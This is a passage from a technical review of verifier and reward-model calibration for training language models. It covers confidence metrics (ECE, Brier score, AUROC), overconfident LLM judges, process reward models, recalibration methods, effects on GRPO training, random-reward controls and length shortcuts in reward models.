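A generative reward model writes a rationale before its verdict, which makes this probability less informative. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) observes that such a judge has already stated its decision in the rationale, so the verdict token only repeats it. If the rationale ends by calling step 3 wrong, "no" is almost certain, even if another rationale for the same solution would have ended in "yes". Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 rationales for each solution and averaged the probabilities. For one solution with an algebra slip, the average was 0.438, which is also what 14 near-certain "yes" verdicts out of 32 would give.

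*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) provides related evidence on accuracy but not calibration. Averaging all of a judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. With averaging, judges did better without a written rationale in 30 of 40 cases.

When a commercial model doesn't reveal token probabilities, a developer can estimate its confidence by repeating the question and counting the verdicts. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with ten requests per case in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Ten requests give a confidence only in steps of 0.1. Repetition measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 1.

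The easiest way to get a confidence score from a judge is to ask it to state a number, but stated numbers tend to cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that most stated values were high even when the answer was wrong. Those models were rating their own answers, so judges of other models' answers may behave differently. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked judges about other models' answers. For one judge, up to 21% of replies contained no usable number, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the failure rate between 2% and 11%.

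A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response to another. If two responses score 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first is σ(3 − 1) = 0.88, but both responses could be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a developer needs a separate calibration layer to turn such a score into a probability. That layer has to learn from labelled outputs how often responses with a given score are correct. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines the relationship between score and correctness separately for each prompt, which suits scores that are not comparable across prompts.

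Developers could put the scores on a common scale by training on comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. But the model would still predict preferences rather than correctness.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

A reliability diagram groups outputs with similar scores into bins and plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average score. If the verifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

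The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *N* outputs, acc(*b*) is the share of them that are correct and conf(*b*) is their average score. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score *s* and the label *y*, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

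$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a verifier scores 100 outputs. It gives 60 of them 0.9, of which 42 are correct, and it gives the other 40 a score of 0.2, of which 8 are correct. The second group is calibrated, since 8 out of 40 is 20%. In the first group only 70% are correct, a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The Brier score is

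$$\frac{42(0.1)^2 + 18(0.9)^2 + 8(0.8)^2 + 32(0.2)^2}{100} = 0.214.$$

The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same outputs.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.214 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 lowered to 0.7 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 for every output | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The constant score has an ECE of zero because half of the outputs are correct, but it can't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 removes the whole calibration error, which contributed 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024 to the original Brier score. The remaining 0.190 comes from correct and wrong outputs that share a score, and only a better verifier could reduce it.

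ECE also needs many labels. With 300 labels in ten bins, chance alone moves each bin's measured accuracy several points away from its true value. Even a perfectly calibrated verifier with evenly spread scores would have an average ECE of about 0.06, falling to about 0.02 with 3,000 labels. Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and the similar log loss as their main measures for this kind of reason, and treat ECE as secondary.

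A high AUROC can hide errors that would matter a great deal in training. Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct. It gives 20 wrong outputs the highest scores and ranks every correct output above the other 880 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 880/900, or 0.98, but a developer who kept the 20 highest-scoring outputs would keep only wrong ones. Gulati and Wunder prove that, in human review, AUROC averages the share of errors caught over every possible review budget, from 0% to 100%. In one of their experiments, they could not establish a difference in AUROC between the judge's yes/no score and a score computed from its internal activations. When they could review only the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, the activation-based score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

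Metrics pooled across prompts can also hide a verifier's failure to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a policy succeeds on 90% of its attempts at the easy ones and 10% at the hard ones. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every response on an easy prompt and 0.1 to every response on a hard one has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.90. But GRPO computes advantages by comparing responses to the same prompt, which would all get the same score, so every advantage would be zero. An auditor should therefore also compute AUROC within prompts, using several responses to each.

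### How overconfident judges are

Tian and colleagues tested 14 language models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One response in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each judge picked a response and stated its confidence. The table shows eight of the judges. Its last column, calculated here from the accuracies, gives the Brier score each judge would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

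| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
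| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Of the 14 judges, only Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the constant. For the other 12, the errors in the stated confidence outweighed any information it carried about which verdicts were right. Changing how confidence was obtained didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's ECE was lowest with stated confidence, at 0.39, compared with 0.47 with repeated verdicts and 0.45 with token probabilities. Mistral-Nemo's was highest with stated confidence, at 0.74, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 with the other two methods.

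Four of the 14 judges were right on fewer than 45% of the pairs, which is suspiciously low because random guessing would be right about half the time. The subtly wrong responses may have misled these judges. Alternatively, the scoring may have counted ties or unusable replies as wrong, in which case part of the measured overconfidence comes from the scoring rule. The figures for the weakest judges are therefore less trustworthy than those for the strongest.

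Later measurements gave similar results, though again mostly for small models. Afrin and Shihab collected 40 questions in each of eight domains and asked judges for the probability that a small model's answer was correct. Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232. Laboratories now have much stronger models, so these scores can't be used to estimate a current judge's calibration, but they are a reason to measure it.

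"Overconfident" can describe two errors that need different repairs. Tian and colleagues measured a judge's confidence in its verdict, whether or not the verdict was favorable. A judge that is overconfident in this sense gives wrong outputs scores too close to 0 and correct ones scores too close to 1. Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier instead overestimated how well the policy did on hard mathematics.

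### Process reward models

It is less obvious what a process reward model's score should predict. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the probability that a particular language model, continuing from the steps written so far, will reach the correct final answer. The paper estimates this probability by sampling many continuations and counting how many succeed. The probability depends on which model continues, since a strong model may finish a half-written proof that a weak one can't. The process reward model receives only the problem and the steps, so its single score can't be calibrated for both models.

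Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, on solutions from six language models. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles its training problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition. Some of the results were:

| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH500: ECE before and after repair | AIME: ECE before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
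| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The scores were mostly too high. Park and colleagues report that the overestimation grew with weaker models and harder problems, but their AIME figures don't fit the claim about weaker models. Llama-3.2-1B, by far the weakest of the six models, had the smallest error, while R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate, had the largest. Perhaps a stronger model's failed solutions look more convincing. Llama's repaired figure on AIME is also less impressive than it seems, because only 0.4% of its attempts succeeded, so scoring every attempt near zero would be almost perfectly calibrated.

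For the repair, Park and colleagues sampled solutions to 500 training problems, estimated the success rate from each intermediate step, and retrained the last layer of the process reward model to predict quantiles of that rate. A 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed nine times out of ten. For a prediction *r̂* and an estimated success rate *p̃*, the loss for quantile β is

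$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

With β = 0.1, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equally large underestimate.

Calibration was useful here because Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, reaching at least one success with probability *C* takes about

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

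attempts. For *C* = 0.99, that means 7 attempts if *p* is 0.5 and 44 if *p* is 0.1. A verifier that reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 would stop after 7 attempts, with only a 52% chance of success. In the experiment on MATH500, the original scores led to about one attempt per problem out of a possible 64, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 23%. With repaired scores, the method used 64% of the possible attempts and solved 46%, compared with 48% for all 64. Choosing the best of a fixed number of solutions would not have needed calibrated scores, because it depends only on their order.

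### Three ways to repair the scores

The usual repairs leave the verifier alone and pass its score through a function fitted to labelled outputs. Temperature scaling and the Platt fit both work on the score's log-odds, logit(*s*) = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)):

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big).$$

Temperature scaling has one parameter, *T*. When *T* is above 1, it pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps if a judge's scores are too extreme in both directions. It can't correct scores that are too high overall, because a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5. The Platt fit can correct this because *b* shifts all the log-odds by the same amount.

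In the worked example, a temperature of 2.59 turns 0.9 into the desired 0.7, but it also turns 0.2, which was already right, into 0.37. A Platt fit with *a* = 0.62 and *b* = −0.52 gets both right. With three or more distinct scores, two parameters may not be enough. Isotonic regression allows any function that never decreases. It sorts the outputs by score, and wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower accuracy than the one before it, it merges the two and assigns both their combined accuracy, which produces a step function.

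More flexible methods need more labels. Afrin and Shihab found that temperature scaling with 16 labels from the target domain improved the Brier score by 0.171 on average and worsened it in 9% of cases. Platt scaling on the same labels improved it by 0.136 and worsened it in 12%. With 16 labels, an accuracy of 50% can be estimated only to within about 25 points, so these gains mostly reflect how bad the original scores were. A verifier that is off by 5 points needs a much more precise correction than 16 labels can provide.

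The Platt fit also requires enough correct and incorrect outputs. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it on 24 items, a fifth of the fits ended with *a* below 0.01, which gives nearly every output the same score. They attribute this to domains where almost all or almost none of the answers were correct. If a policy solves 17% of its tasks, 100 labels include only about 17 correct outputs, so one or two hundred labels is a sensible minimum. Isotonic regression can need many more because it estimates a separate accuracy for each step of the staircase. Estimating an accuracy of 50% to within 5 points takes about 400 labels, so ten steps could need several thousand. The auditor also has to set some labels aside to test the repaired scores, because the fitted function will look better calibrated than it is on the outputs used to fit it.

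None of the three methods can repair a wrong ranking, because an increasing function never moves a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one. In the four-response example from the first section, the verifier gave the wrong response C 0.6 and the correct response B 0.3. Recalibration could change these scores to 0.4 and 0.35, but C would still rank above B. AUROC therefore stays the same, except that isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties. In Afrin and Shihab's transfers between domains, average AUROC fell from 0.611 to 0.589 after isotonic regression.

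### Why a repair may not transfer

Labels from one domain are a poor substitute for labels from another. Afrin and Shihab fitted a Platt correction on one domain and applied it to a second, for every ordered pair of their eight domains and each of eight judges. This worsened the Brier score in 34% of the 448 cases, compared with 13% for temperature scaling. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose original scores were better, the transferred Platt correction did harm on average, while one fitted on 16 labels from the target domain helped.

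The difference in accuracy between the two domains predicts these failures poorly. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Scores can be related to correctness in opposite ways in two domains with the same accuracy.

Unlabelled outputs from the new domain aren't enough to recalibrate the scores either, as Afrin and Shihab show with a short proof. Suppose every output in that domain gets the same score. Either 25% or 75% of the outputs could be correct, and the unlabelled data would look identical in both cases. Any method would therefore return the same probability in both, and it would be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. One can still try to correct the scores by assuming, for example, that only the share of correct outputs has changed. This correction worked on artificial data built to satisfy the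 assumption, but it made the scores worse about half the time on the real domains.

Recalibration also changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a system accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. A Platt correction fitted on other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the expected cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A developer who recalibrates a verifier for use as a filter has to choose the threshold again.

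### Errors that an average hides

Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.7 to 200 outputs, 100 on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. If 90 of the outputs on easy problems and 50 of those on hard problems are correct, 70% are correct overall and the ECE is 0. But the scores are 0.2 too low on easy problems and 0.2 too high on hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in language models' confidence across a range of tests, with the greatest overconfidence on difficult tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. An auditor therefore needs to check calibration separately by difficulty, by domain and by the model that produced the outputs.

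*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this to the biases of judges. If a judge favours long answers, its confidence is too high when the answer it prefers is the longer one. The paper defines the bias for a group *g* as the largest average gap between outcome and score in any band *I* of scores:

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \Big|\,E\big[\,y - s \;\big|\; g,\ s \in I\,\big]\Big|.$$

Its method, CaLLM, uses multicalibration, which corrects the scores until these gaps are small in many overlapping groups at once. The correction takes both the judge's score and a numerical representation of the two answers as input, so it can find groups that nobody has specified.

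The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model that Meta released in August 2026, as a judge on five sets of human preferences. CaLLM reduced the calibration error of the judge's original scores by a median across datasets of about 64% when answers were grouped by position, 60% when grouped by length, and 46% when grouped by whether they came from the judge's own model family. Methods that apply one correction to every score did worse in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Telling CaLLM which answer was longer reduced the calibration error for the length groups by another 32% on average.

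CaLLM also raised the judge's accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Its correction depends on the answers, so it can change their ranking, for example by lowering the score of an overrated long answer but not that of a short one. Applying a single increasing function to all the scores could not have changed the ranking.

The labels limit what calibration can achieve. CaLLM's results were least consistent on the two smallest datasets, which have 709 and about 3,000 comparisons. If the people who supplied the preferences also favoured long answers for their length, a judge calibrated to their choices will keep that preference.

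With a few hundred labels, an auditor can at least compare the average score with the accuracy in each group. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is never smaller than this difference, so a large gap shows a problem, but a small one may hide errors that cancel out. If 300 labels are split evenly across six groups, each group's accuracy is uncertain by up to about 14 points. A sample of this size would reveal errors as large as those of Park and colleagues' process reward model on AIME, but not a gap of 5 points.

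## Does a better-calibrated verifier train a better model?

Recalibrating a verifier with a single increasing function changes its scores but not its ranking of outputs. The new scores can therefore train a better model only if the training method uses more than the ranking.

### What each use of a score is sensitive to

| Use | What matters | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* selection | Which output scores highest | Any change that keeps the order |
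| Filter with a fixed threshold | Which outputs score above the threshold | Any change that moves no output across it |
| Group-relative training without division | Differences between scores on the same prompt | A constant added to all scores on a prompt |
| Group-relative training with division by the standard deviation | The relative sizes of those differences | A constant added to all scores on a prompt, or a positive factor that multiplies them |

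*VeriGate* (2026) proves the result in the last row for a method that scores individual steps. The constant and the factor may differ from prompt to prompt, so a verifier can be poorly calibrated without this affecting training.

This no longer holds if the method first adds up the step scores of each solution. A constant error of 0.1 per step adds 1 to the total of a ten-step solution and 2 to that of a twenty-step one, so training would favour longer solutions.

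Multiplying the scores by the same factor on every prompt may not matter much, even without the division. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) points out that Adam, a widely used optimisation algorithm, rescales its updates, which cancels such a factor. But scale matters when a developer combines the score with something else, such as a unit-test result or a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halving the scores then doubles the relative weight of the penalty.

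Most calibration errors are more complex than adding a constant or multiplying by a factor. The classifier in the previous section was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so its log-odds are about 1.6 too high if the policy is right only 17% of the time. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect on four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Calibrated score | Advantage | Score with log-odds 1.6 too high | Advantage |
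|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.55 | 0.98 | +0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.68 | +0.09 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.35 | −0.24 |

Best-of-four selection still picks A. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 now keeps B, which has only a 30% chance of being correct. Group-relative training now makes B more likely, because the distortion raises B's score by more than the group's average. So a distortion that preserves the order changes the size of the updates, and it can reverse their direction for a response near the average. Ranking errors do more damage. If the verifier swapped the calibrated scores of A and C, A's advantage would fall from +0.55 to −0.25.

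Other training methods depend on the scores to different degrees. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a method that uses reward values to set the target probability of every candidate response, and acknowledges that this makes the method more sensitive to calibration than one that uses only pairwise order.

Best-of-*n* selection does not depend on calibration, but random ranking errors harm it more than they harm reinforcement learning. Hou tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems, degrading an exact checker and using it for both selection and training. With a perfect checker, choosing among 32 samples raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, and training raised it from 18.3% to 44.4%. The table gives the share of each gain that remained with the degraded checker.

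| Checker | Gain kept in best-of-32 | Gain kept in training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 14% | 61% and 83% (on a different test set) |
| Checks only the answer's format | About 1% | 30% and 16% |

Training averages over many responses, so a single wrong verdict matters less than in selection, where one wrongly accepted answer can spoil the result for a whole question. Dividing by the standard deviation does not exactly remove the effect of the flips on the expected update, though Hou also argues that it does. For a policy that is right 18% of the time, the earlier formula *J*/σ gives an average gap in advantage of 2.60 with a perfect checker and 1.86 with 10% of verdicts flipped. Averaging and Adam's rescaling explain the small loss more convincingly.

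### Two verifiers that select equally well

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers for software agents, which edit a code base over many steps to resolve a reported issue. Each verifier reads the full record of an attempt and answers YES or NO, and the probability of YES relative to NO is the score. The team evaluated the verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects.

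Two early verifiers, A and B, seemed equally good at choosing among several attempts. Selection with A raised the share of resolved issues by 4.7 points, and selection with B raised it by 4.5. As rewards, they behaved very differently. Training with A improved the policy smoothly, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed. A's AUROC was 0.095 higher, and its ECE was about a third of B's. (One sentence in the paper says that model A gives the misleading signals. The rest of the paper contradicts this, so the sentence presumably means B.)

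Calibration may not explain the collapse, because B was also worse at ranking and the two verifiers had different training data. Both learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's set had two successes for every failure and came from several models and several collections of tasks. B's had four failures for every success, and came from a single collection of tasks and from models other than the policy. B may therefore have scored the new kinds of attempt that the policy produced during training less reliably. AUROC and ECE on a fixed set of attempts would not measure this.

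The AUROC figures are also hard to interpret because Shum and colleagues pool attempts at all 500 issues instead of comparing attempts at the same issue.

This confounding is likely whenever researchers compare separately trained verifiers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2 also tended to be accurate. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, selection depended little on calibration. The policy Qwen3-Coder-Max resolved 71.8% of issues when a verifier with an ECE of 0.299 chose among 32 attempts, and 71.0% when the verifier had an ECE of 0.121.

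Shum and colleagues then trained policies with four rewards, one of them from a third verifier that they describe as poorly calibrated. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests plus SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
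| Unit tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated verifier did much worse on every benchmark, which is good evidence that success at best-of-*n* selection is not enough to qualify a verifier as a reward. But the results do not isolate the effect of calibration, because that verifier also had a lower AUROC and had learned from 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM.

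The combined reward does show a safe way to use an imperfect verifier. An attempt that passed the unit tests received 1 plus SWE-RM's score, and a finished attempt that failed them received only the score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier could rank passing attempts against each other, and failed ones likewise, but could not rank a failed attempt above one that passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with this reward resolved 54.8% of issues, while the one trained on unit tests alone resolved 51.8%.

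Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for calibration. If the verifier's score *r*(*y*) for output *y* serves directly as the reward, the average update is the left-hand expression below. The ideal update is the right-hand expression, where *c*(*y*) is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

$$E\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] \qquad\qquad E\big[c(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

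The term ∇log π(*y*) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes *y* more likely. Calibration doesn't guarantee that the two expressions are equal, although the paper claims it does. The constant score of 0.5 in the previous section's example was perfectly calibrated, but a constant reward favours no output, so the left-hand expression is zero. The right-hand expression favours the correct half of the outputs, so it generally isn't zero. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the score matches each output's own probability of being correct, which requires the verifier to tell outputs apart as well as be calibrated.

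### Calibrated decision rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor made a more controlled comparison. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same competition problems for 100 steps and changed only the reward.

Language models can favour an option because of its position in a list, so Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the verifier its multiple-choice question with the options in both orders and average the two probabilities. If "correct" gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the debiased score is 0.6. They then apply a Platt fit, which multiplies the score's log-odds by 1.036 and subtracts 0.556, turning 0.6 into 0.47. They fitted these two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models (the figure in the paper's abstract is "about a hundred labels") and kept them fixed throughout training.

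The comparison includes a second judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model as the verifier. Both use the same prompt and debiasing, and each has its own Platt fit on the same labels. The second judge's score comes from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities, computed with a softmax, whereas Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier was trained further to make decisions and has a separate output layer for them. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

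| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | – |
| Random, 0 or 1 with equal probability | 72.8% | +0.65 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | +3.35 |
| Calibrated verifier | 76.8% | +4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 |

Training with the calibrated verifier worked about as well as training with the reference answers, even though the verifier had no access to them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.50 points better.

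Only the comparison with the softmax judge bears on calibration, and it is inconclusive. The policy trained with the calibrated verifier scored 1.3 points higher, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.1, but halfway through training it was behind, at 73.9% against 74.8%. Evaluating a single checkpoint twice gave scores almost a point apart, and each reward had only one training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

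The verifier's scores were, however, clearly better calibrated. On the 25,600 answers that each policy wrote during its own training run, the verifier had an ECE of 0.074 and the softmax judge had an ECE of 0.141. Better calibration might not produce a better policy, because group-relative training ignores any part of a judge's error that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Both judges scored answers too low on average, the verifier by 0.04 to 0.06 and the softmax judge by 0.09 to 0.13, and these average errors account for more than half of each judge's ECE.

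The verifier also ranked answers better. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it gave that answer the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge. But in 57% of all groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so there was no ranking to improve. Even if the 1.3-point difference is real, it could come from better ranking rather than better calibration.

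Holding the underlying model constant therefore didn't isolate the effect of calibration, and both judges had been through the same recalibration procedure. A direct test would train one policy on a verifier's raw scores and another on the same verifier's recalibrated scores. The ranking would be identical at the start, and any lasting difference between the policies across several runs would come from the values of the scores. Neither Agnihotri and Kapoor nor Shum and colleagues ran this test.

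Agnihotri and Kapoor do blame calibration for a weaker result on hard problems. They trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the untrained one solved at most three times in eight. For this run, the verifier also estimated where the first error was, and the reward became

$$r + (1-r)\times 0.5\times \text{progress},$$

where *r* is the calibrated score and progress is the expected share of the solution that comes before the first error. A solution with a score of 0.2 and a probable error halfway through gets 0.4. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. The gap could again be noise, since its interval runs from −2.9 to +0.5.

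Agnihotri and Kapoor point to the overconfidence already described (an average score of 0.28 against an accuracy of 17%) and to the small gap between rewards for correct and wrong answers. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas rewards based on the answer key would have been 1 and 0. But partial credit would have raised the reward for wrong answers even if the scores had been perfectly calibrated, because a wrong solution with a score of zero and an error halfway through would still receive 0.25. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems but have not yet tried it.

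Both results may also fail to generalise. All the problems were mathematical, and the policy was tiny compared with the verifier, so some of the gain may reflect a strong model teaching a weak one. Both authors work for FuturixAI, which built the verifier, but the verifier is public, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

### Why a random-reward control is needed

The random reward in Agnihotri and Kapoor's table is an important control because random rewards can improve a model even though they contain no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Comparing the trained model only with the untrained one would therefore have made a useless verifier look excellent.

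Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao, Li and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the limit applies, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping can therefore strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, often reason by writing code without running it. The frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and it seems to have helped these models. Random and other spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

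*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems, and that training helped it recall them. On newly generated calculation problems, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested whether models could complete benchmark questions from partial prompts, and found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a smaller model from the same family and also tested on MATH500, so their experiment needed the control.

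Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) found large gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. They conclude that the outcome depends on abilities that a model already has but does not yet use reliably.

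Results varied widely between runs. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run. That run accounted for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain, and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A researcher who had done only one random-reward run would probably have concluded that random rewards do nothing. Mao and colleagues trained for 500 steps on a fixed set of responses, so results may vary less in other settings. Still, Agnihotri and Kapoor's +0.65 comes from one run, and several more would make it a much stronger control.

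The random-reward control matters most for claims that a verifier caused an improvement. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the policy trained with the calibrated verifier beat the random-reward policy by 4.0 points, with an interval from 2.05 to 6.05. This difference is a better estimate of the verifier's contribution than the 4.65-point gain over the untrained model. The control matters less when comparing two verifiers, because both policies go through the same training process, so Shum and colleagues' comparison is still informative without a random-reward run.

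Comparison with a random reward also can't rule out every uninteresting source of improvement. In Hou's experiment, a reward for correct formatting alone produced 16–30% of the gain from correct rewards. Adding three worked examples to the prompt had an even larger effect, raising the untrained model's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few examples. Before concluding that a model learned mathematics from a verifier, a developer should therefore also train a policy with a format-only reward and test the untrained model with a good prompt.

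## How do tests on inputs and outputs show that a verifier relies on a shortcut?

A calibrated verifier can still measure the wrong property. If longer answers are usually better, a verifier that responds only to length will rank answers fairly well, and recalibration can turn its scores into accurate probabilities. Its scores become misleading when training produces answers that are long but no better. An auditor can look for such shortcuts without access to the verifier's internals by changing its inputs and checking whether the score changes as it should.

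### Why held-out accuracy can't expose a shortcut

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the categories, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by location rather than appearance.

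Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a random part of the dataset that they keep out of training. A random split preserves the dataset's correlations, so a shortcut that works on the training data also works on the held-out data. *RRM* (2024) notes that if the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting words or tokens.

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 pairs, and the better response is longer in 800 of them. One verifier always prefers the longer response. Another judges quality but makes a mistake on a random 20% of pairs.

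| Verifier | Correct when the better response is longer | Correct when it is shorter | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the longer response | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% |
| Judges quality, with random errors | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 80% |

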